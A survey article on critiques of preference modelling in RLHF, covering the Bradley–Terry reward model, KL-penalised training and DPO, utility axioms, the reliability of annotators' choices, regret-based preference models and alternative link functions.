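# Critiques of preference modelling in RLHF and of the single scalar reward

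## How human comparisons become a reward, and what that assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but that developers cannot write down as a rule. For example, nobody has a formula for a clear explanation, but most people can say which of two explanations is clearer. Developers usually collect many such comparisons, use them to fit a second model that gives each answer a number, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

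Critics have objected to each of these steps. Some doubt that people's choices reflect their preferences, or that a single number can represent those preferences. Others doubt that a model should aim to satisfy preferences at all.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers that a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. The third, preference fine-tuning, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLHF is the dominant method for it. Preference data therefore matter most where answers can't be checked independently, which makes a wrong assumption about the data hard to catch.

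### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) set out the method that much later work follows. Forty contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

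Labellers preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the gain extended beyond the people who did the labelling. The method can therefore produce answers that people like better, even if some of its assumptions are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues said that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

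The basic unit of data is a comparison in which an annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators marked this on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a binary signal, chosen or rejected, before training the reward model.

To get from choices to scores, developers need a theory of how people choose. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e^r, so that r can be any real number, the rule becomes

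P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The function σ is the link function: it turns a difference between two scores into a probability of choice. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 predicts that annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

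Nobody observes r. The reward model estimates it. In the standard design this is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer instead of predicting the next word. For each comparison in the data, the training procedure computes

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

and adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the rejected answer scores 1 higher it is 1.31. Minimising the average is the same as finding the scores under which the choices in the data were most probable (the statistician's "maximum likelihood").

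If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the reward gap that best fits their choices is almost exactly 1. If all 100 choose A, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes the data slightly more probable. The rest of the data and the limits of training then stop the gap from growing, not the annotators' judgments of this pair.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the founding paper of the modern method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make errors when one option is far better, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry formula implies that they don't. Annotators could also mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare. The researchers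 left the incomparable pairs out of the database, so the reward model never learned from cases in which a person had declined to rank.

### From a score to a trained model

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to score well on it. They do not let it chase the score freely. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the model it started from, they look for the π that maximises

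expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety when the model might otherwise produce only a single high-scoring answer.

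This problem has an exact solution. The best policy (the field's word for a model that chooses outputs) is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. The proof is short. Solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*.

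Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability, the better one scores 1 higher, and β = 0.5. The odds of the better answer start at 1 to 1 and become e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, so it now appears 88% of the time. This mixture is the best compromise between score and penalty. If the worse answer scores 0 and the better one 1, the mixture gives an objective of 0.72 after the penalty, compared with 0.50 for leaving the model alone and 0.65 for always giving the better answer.

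The choice of β affects how the trained model handles disagreement among annotators. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of annotators chose the better answer. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model gives the better answer 73% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With β = 0.1 it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time. The comparison data do not determine β, so the same data can produce either result. These percentages come from the exact solution, which reinforcement learning aims for but only approximates in practice.

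It also permits a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round, so that the reward is expressed through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. This leaves the Bradley–Terry formula with the language model's probabilities in place of scores. Developers can therefore apply the logistic loss to the language model itself, using β log(π/π_ref) as the score of each answer. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It gives the same result in the example above, where predicting that people choose the better answer 73% of the time with β = 0.5 requires the language model to give that answer 88% of the time.

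DPO is simpler to run than standard RLHF, but the critique of preference modelling still applies to it. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) distinguish two approximations in standard RLHF. Developers convert comparisons between answers into a score for each answer alone, and they rely on a reward model to score answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO removes the reward model but keeps the conversion. If people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO has the same error as standard RLHF, and the error is harder to see because there are no separate scores to inspect.

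### What kind of number the reward is

An ordinal score gives only the order of the answers, as finishing places do in a race. With a cardinal score, the sizes of the gaps also mean something, as they do with finishing times. A developer who generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one uses only the order, but training under a KL penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps. Doubling every score in the example leaves the ranking the same, but the better answer's probability rises from 88% to 98%.

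The zero point, by contrast, is arbitrary for each prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the best policy. So if a poem scores 4 and tax advice written for a different prompt scores 2, the comparisons alone do not show that the poem is the better answer.

Annotators only say which answer they choose, so the reward model infers the size of the gap between two answers' rewards from how often annotators choose each one. But the same frequency can have different causes. If annotators choose A 73% of the time, everybody may slightly prefer A and sometimes err, or 73% of people may strongly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases.

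*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the type of action that wins most comparisons has the lower average value. An evaluator always values actions of type A at 1, and values actions of type B at 10 in the 40% of cases where the evaluator recognises their merit and at 0 in the 60% where the evaluator overlooks it. A wins most of the comparisons, although B averages 4 even by the evaluator's own valuations.

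The idea of inferring a scale from people's choices is much older than machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the impression a thing makes on a person varies from moment to moment, and that a person comparing two things picks the one that makes the stronger impression at the time. The distance between the two on a mental scale can then be estimated from how often each is chosen. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities of the same form from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer.

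Economics supplied a different reason for using numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on the theory of games, considered a person who chooses between lotteries, that is, between options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They showed that four conditions are enough to justify a cardinal score:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
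- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

A person who meets all four conditions behaves as if they assigned each outcome a single number, its utility, and maximised the expected value of that number. RLHF also maximises an expected value, since a language model is in effect a lottery over answers, so the theorem seems to justify the whole procedure. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes it as the result the field relies on when it fits a scalar reward. He adds that essentially none of the conditions hold in practice, because preferences drift while people label, depend on how the interface frames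 the question, can form cycles when the options are complex, and have many dimensions.

Another gap between the theorem and the method would remain even if people met every condition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive their scale from choices between gambles, whereas annotators compare finished answers, and the reward model's scale comes from how consistently they choose. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two scales agree.

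A scalar reward may still be useful if it represents a person's preferences only roughly, since the axioms are conditions for representing them exactly. Lambert himself calls the Bradley–Terry formulas a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, and InstructGPT is some evidence for that. It is harder to determine where the approximation fails and how much damage the failure does once a developer optimises against it.

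In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined the statistical and decision-theoretic ideas by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to human choices and using a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise it. Their systems learned most of the tasks they attempted with between half an hour and five hours of human time. Tasks such as a simulated backflip had no obvious reward function for a programmer to write. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to a general-purpose language model, whose outputs can be better or worse in many more ways than a backflip can.

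### Two inventories from 2023

Systematic criticism began in 2023 with two papers that tried to list the premises RLHF depends on. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the method's history. They argue that its optimisation tools came from control theory, where engineers can usually define success (using the least energy, for instance), and were then applied to language, where no one can define it. They separate assumptions, which some theoretical literature states and defends, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt without stating them.

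| Assumptions | Presumptions |
|---|---|
| Human preferences and goals exist. | Finite data are enough to reach optimal solutions in complex environments. |
| All of them can be quantified and measured. | Preferences that shift with time and context do not spoil a reward function. |
| A higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. | Pairwise preferences are an adequate basis for human values. |
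| Optimal solutions to reward maximisation exist. | One model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing their utilities. |
| | The only preferences in the model come from the data collected for it. |
| | RLHF extracts users' preferences uniformly. |

The right-hand column is more damaging. Economists have argued for decades over whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. As Lambert and colleagues point out, a developer who pools many annotators' choices in one reward model takes a side in that argument, usually without noticing. The fifth presumption is of a different kind, and an experiment could test it. A reward model starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, and may retain biases from that training that no annotator expressed.

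Casper and colleagues organise their survey by pipeline stage, with separate headings for human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They also distinguish tractable problems, such as careless annotators, which better practice within RLHF could solve, from fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer a form of RLHF could overcome. They call the usual way of fitting a reward model "doubly-misspecified". An individual's values are hard to represent with a reward function because they depend on context and change over time, and a single function cannot represent a diverse society. They class both problems as fundamental.

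Their evidence for the second fault includes agreement rates. In three of the best-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. The standard practice is to treat the remaining disagreement as noise around one true score. Some of it surely is noise, since people get tired and misread things. But where the disagreement reflects a real difference in values, treating it as noise lets the majority win, and a developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether annotators made mistakes or held different values.

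Both papers are better at identifying assumptions than at measuring how much harm results when each one is false. Casper and colleagues concede that their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp, and that many of the problems occur throughout machine learning, not only in RLHF. A false assumption may do little harm if the resulting errors are small or cancel out, which has to be checked case by case.

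The assumptions also differ in how much they presuppose. Arranged from the single click to the purpose of the whole exercise, they form a chain in which a developer may have good grounds for one link and none for the next:

1. The choice an annotator makes records a preference, and not haste, the layout of the screen or the confident tone of an answer.
2. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule closely enough for their frequencies to reveal the gaps between scores, although Hao Sun and colleagues have since asked whether a reward model needs more than the right order.
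3. Preferences are transitive, so that answers line up from worst to best and do not go round in a circle.
4. Preferences are complete, so that a person who cannot rank two answers must find them equally good.
5. One number can hold everything that makes an answer good, including qualities that pull against each other, as the reward hypothesis (the claim that any goal amounts to maximising a scalar reward) would imply.
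6. One score can stand for many people, including those who disagree.
7. Satisfying people's preferences is what an aligned model ought to do, a view that Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors call preferentism.

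## Checking what an annotator's choice records

Reward models are trained on the assumption that every choice an annotator makes is evidence of a preference. A developer who relies on this assumption needs to know whether the annotator had a preference at all, and what the annotator was comparing when choosing between the answers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that critics of preference data should first ask whether annotators' responses are preferences at all. Most criticism begins instead with how to combine the choices of people who have stable preferences but want different things. Applying sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to annotation, they conclude that some responses in RLHF datasets aren't preferences, in which case no method of combining them will help.

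### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers to several of them correlated only weakly. Many people seemed to have no settled view. Survey researchers call answers given without a settled view "non-attitudes". People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can sharply change the distribution of answers.

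The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability in 1971. People would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. If they had been reporting a ranking they already held, both methods would have given the same order. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference does reflect things the person cares about, but rewording the question may bring out different ones. Some RLHF datasets contain choices between answers and others contain ratings, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's result suggests that the two need not agree.

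Annotators can also interpret the same question differently without realising it. If the instructions ask for the more helpful answer, one annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. The question then lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in every group that takes it. Annotators may therefore disagree even though they share the same values. A developer who mistakes this for a clash of values might train a separate model for each group, when clearer instructions would have solved the problem.

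Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, though they describe them as lying on a continuum from no signal to a strong one.

| Response | What happened | How it shows itself | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it. | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference, such as a greeting | Exclude it or give it less weight. |
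| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. | Different answers to equivalent questions, where several ways of judging are reasonable | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution. |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the answer, the task or the scale. | Scores that make no sense, such as a high one for a reply that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators. |
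| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one. | Similar answers over time and across wordings, in line with the person's related views and behaviour | Train on it. |

A developer can try to tell these apart by showing an item again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two answers, or comparing an annotator's responses to different items that involve the same value. Each test yields a score, which for repeated items is the share on which the annotator gives the same answer or, on a 100-point scale, comes within about 15 points of it. Failure on repeats suggests a non-attitude, failure on rewording suggests a constructed preference, and failure on order suggests careless answering. None of these tests would detect an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person answers consistently. Finding such differences in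 interpretation takes interviews or statistical comparisons of how groups respond to each item.

### Tests on existing data

In most preference datasets, annotators rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets that contain repeats or near-repeats. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Neither test uses the pairwise choices that reward models usually learn from. This matters because an annotator could score an answer 87 on one day and 54 on another, and still choose it over the same alternative both times.

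PRISM compares 683 pairs of similar items, each pair scored by one person, and counts a pair as inconsistent if the scores differ by at least 15 points. By that measure, 136 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The rate depends heavily on how one selects the pairs, and an appendix that draws on a much larger pool puts it at 54.9%. More than half of the 136 pairs also involve two different answers, and a person who scores different answers differently isn't being inconsistent.

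After further filtering, 44 cases remained in which one person had given inconsistent scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

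The individual examples are more convincing than the proportions. The researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic content as non-attitudes and take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful, but their coding rules made that result likely. They also matched the prompt and the answer but not the rest of the conversation, and the same reply may deserve different scores at different points in a conversation. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the results don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

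PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers used pairs of similar prompts to test the effect of wording. They found seven pairs, which gave 673 comparisons across the 100 annotators. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent and decided which prompt was worse in each of the other four. On the equivalent pairs, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. On the other four pairs, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points worse in 7.9% of comparisons.

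Whether the reactor prompts are equivalent is debatable. On average, annotators rated the first 15 points more harmful, so many of them may have seen a real difference between overriding controls and asking for more power. The paper also reports that 35.7% of the PluriHarms comparisons were inconsistent, but this figure counts every gap of 15 points or more. In about 106 of those 240 gaps, by the paper's finer classification, the annotator correctly rated the worse prompt as more harmful.

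In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the sample is too small to establish that the two rates really differ. The researchers then dropped the "slightly better" judgments and developed their reward model on the 291 pairs with a clear preference.

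People can be more consistent when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, every new rating fell within one point of the old one. But one point is a quarter of that scale's range, so this is a looser standard than 15 points out of 100.

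### What filtering out annotators can prove

According to the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

The researchers first calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they divided the variance of that person's ratings by the variance of randomly chosen sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. A low ratio means the person gives similar ratings to prompts within a theme.

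Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those with above-median ratios. If a developer dropped the more inconsistent half of the annotators, the overall mean would rise by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

For the verdicts, the researchers simulated a small annotation project. They repeatedly drew five annotators, took a majority vote on whether a prompt's harm rating crossed 50, and compared the results with those from the full pool. When they drew only from the consistent half, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. When they drew only from the inconsistent half, it changed for 11, or 7.3%. The appendix doesn't explain how the 18.6% was calculated. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the figure comes from, but only the 17 show the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. The appendix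 also gives no baseline for keeping a random half of the annotators, which would change some verdicts too, especially since Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range.

The ratio can also count a failure to distinguish between prompts as consistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that run from harmless to very harmful. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another finds the whole subject alarming and rates all five at 90, but varies more on other themes. The ratio treats the second annotator as more consistent, and that annotator also has the higher average. The link between consistency and strictness could therefore arise even if the "inconsistent" annotators were the more careful ones. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to vary in harmfulness. They had a language model write eleven versions of each request, from benign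 to clearly harmful, before selecting the final set, and people's ratings followed the intended levels fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.59).

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can show that the result depends on whom the developer counts, but not that the remaining annotators are right, because nobody has an independent measure of how harmful the prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for validity, and they leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so developers can't screen for it in advance. Removing these annotators would still make the dataset stricter about harm, so a developer who does it is partly setting policy.

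One possible defence of current practice is that individual inconsistencies average out, leaving stable totals. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in language models' answers, gives some support for this. It repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement carried a label and 0.966 when it didn't, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But if most annotators share a bias, such as a liking for confident wording, it will appear in both halves and averaging won't remove it.

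### A weak preference or none

Random-utility models such as Bradley–Terry already assume that a person's choices vary. On this view, an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently, but they argue that the model can't distinguish this annotator from one who has no opinion, or from one whose choice depends on wording or presentation order.

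The random-utility reply still exposes a weakness in the repeat test. If an annotator chooses A with probability 0.75 each time, independently, two choices will match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone who picks at random. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' formal framework, a person with a genuine preference should give the same answer almost every time, which rules out the weak preferences that Bradley–Terry allows. The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does not prove that anyone lacked a preference, because, leaving ties aside, agreement would also be 68% if every participant had a favourite and chose it 80% of the time.

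Telling a weak preference from none therefore takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between 62.5% and 50%. With 100, it falls to 5 points. In the paper's example budget, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per annotator and adds only $250.

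Developers could also fit a more elaborate model, such as one that estimates a separate error rate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types of response need different remedies, and that a developer can't tell from an extra parameter whether to discard an answer or rewrite the question.

The effect of annotators who have no opinion depends on how they choose. Suppose informed annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. If half of all annotators have no opinion and pick at random, the share falls to 69% and the fitted gap to 0.8. The better answer still scores higher, but the reward model underestimates the difference. If those annotators instead tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length, and collecting more data of the same kind won't correct this.

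### What people compare

Even if an annotator has a stable preference, it may be unclear what the preference is about, particularly when people judge behaviour that unfolds over several steps, like the video clips that Christiano and colleagues used. The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, the total reward collected during the clip. An alternative is that they compare regret, how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best decisions available.

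Write V for the highest total reward that is still obtainable from a given situation onwards. If chance plays no part, then

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

Under the partial return assumption, people choose clip 1 over clip 2 with probability σ(return₁ − return₂). Under the regret assumption, the probability is σ(regret₂ − regret₁), since lower regret is better.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how the two can differ. A vehicle loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches its goal. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts five steps away, so V(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, while in the other it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away.

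| Clip | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Both vehicles have earned the same reward so far. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people will split evenly, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the vehicle heading for the goal. Knox and colleagues expect readers to agree with the regret model. They also report that in their 2022 experiments, the regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model and needed fewer labels to learn from.

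The regret model also assumes that the annotator knows what the best continuation would be. A person can see that at a glance on a small map, but in a long conversation or a large programming task, the annotator would have to guess how the rest will go. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model does not describe human preferences in every case.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox and colleagues then ask what happens if people judge by regret while the developer assumes partial return. Their answer uses the advantage of an action, which is 0 for the best action available and more negative the worse the action is. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a step away has −2 because it wastes a move and makes the remaining journey one step longer. A clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed.

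Both preference models add up a number for each step and apply the logistic function to the difference between the totals. The same fitting procedure therefore works for either model and recovers whichever number the annotators' choices reflect. If annotators judge by regret, the procedure estimates advantages, which the developer mistakes for rewards.

Treating advantages as rewards is often harmless. If the estimates are exact, the best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a system that maximises its total score will take the best action every time, as it would under the true reward. The mistake can also speed up training. Under the true reward, the system loses 1 point per step whichever way the vehicle goes, so it has to learn the right direction from later results. The advantage shows the right direction immediately. In simulations, a standard learning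 algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward.

Errors in the estimated scores cause problems, especially errors in the zero point, which can't be determined by comparing clips of equal length or answers to one prompt. Suppose the fitted scores are 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A vehicle that shuttles back and forth then gains 1 point per round trip, and does better by never arriving. Scores that are too low can make a system stop when it should carry on.

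Knox and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds, using choices simulated from the regret model. They compared a system that treated the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference went the way they had predicted from whether the system could gain by going round a loop. Extending the clips past the end of the task, with a true reward of 0 for each extra step, reduced the problem by moving the zero point closer to its correct value. They suggest that this may explain why the usual method works well even though it describes people poorly. But they warn developers against trusting it blindly, since errors can still push a system towards or away from finishing the task. The simulated choices were based on regret, so evidence that people judge this way has to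 come from elsewhere.

For language models, the result mostly changes how one interprets the score. Developers usually treat each answer as a complete task and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision if the score is a reward, because rewards are meant to accumulate. If the score is an advantage, the annotator has already taken the later effects into account, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct. The code is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter to a developer who wanted to add up scores over a conversation or reuse the reward model in a new setting, because an advantage depends on what can happen afterwards.

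### Changing how people judge

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the model instead of looking for a better model of people. Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point per move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers taught everyone these values beforehand, so they could compare what an algorithm learned from the choices with the true reward.

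They tried three interventions: showing people each path's partial return or regret, training them to calculate one of these, and changing only the wording of the question. Each intervention had a control group.

| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
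| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

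The last column is based on the researchers' visual comparison of performance curves, and most of the groups are small. Displaying the quantity worked well, but it requires the developer to know the true reward already. Training is more practical, but people trained to calculate regret did not move towards it in their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task exhausted them. There was also less room for improvement, because people in the control group were already closer to the regret model than trained participants were to partial return.

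Rewording the question takes the least effort. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted this question to make people think about the outcome they could expect after each path, but it moved choices significantly towards regret. Even a carefully chosen question can therefore have unintended effects.

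One can object that this training fits people to the method. A person who cares where a path leads will leave that out when the question is about immediate outcomes. Their choices then fit the partial-return model better because they reflect less of what the person cares about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. In the experiment, they had assigned the values, so they could compare the learned reward with them. With real annotators, a developer would see only that the choices fit the model better. That could happen whether the training had helped people express their values or had replaced those values with the developer's rule.

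The objection is weaker because no way of asking is neutral, including "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. They conclude that annotation resembles a survey more than an observation of stable preferences. They note that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when annotators compare single answers, as they still do in most RLHF for language models, and they expect their interventions to be most useful for tasks with many steps.

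Their interventions work because people are sensitive to how a question is put, and Ghafouri and colleagues treat this same sensitivity as a fault in the data. This limits what a consistency test can establish, because an annotator who has learned a rule thoroughly will apply it to repeated, reworded and reordered items alike, and will pass even if the rule leaves out something the annotator cares about.

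## Choosing the rule that links scores to choices

A developer who trusts the annotations still has to decide how to turn them into scores. The Bradley–Terry model does this with the logistic curve σ as its link function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this model as the standard framework for reward models. But many other curves also rise from 0 to 1, and a single choice doesn't show which one is right.

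In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) asked what justifies the logistic curve and whether developers need it. They keep the scalar reward and reject only the need to fit it with Bradley–Terry. ICLR accepted the paper as an oral presentation in 2025, under the title *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*.

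### Ranking chatbots and scoring answers

Bradley–Terry is easiest to justify when a few competitors play many matches. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. Scoring N competitors from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the best known methods need about N log³ N. For the arena's 130 scores, ignoring constant factors, that is about 630 and 15,000 comparisons, far fewer than it had collected.

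In reward modelling, each answer is a competitor and usually appears in only one comparison. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons may therefore contain 80,000 answers. Estimating a separate score for each of N answers takes on the order of N log N comparisons, which here is about 900,000, so the dataset is far too small. The reward model must also score new answers that no annotator has seen.

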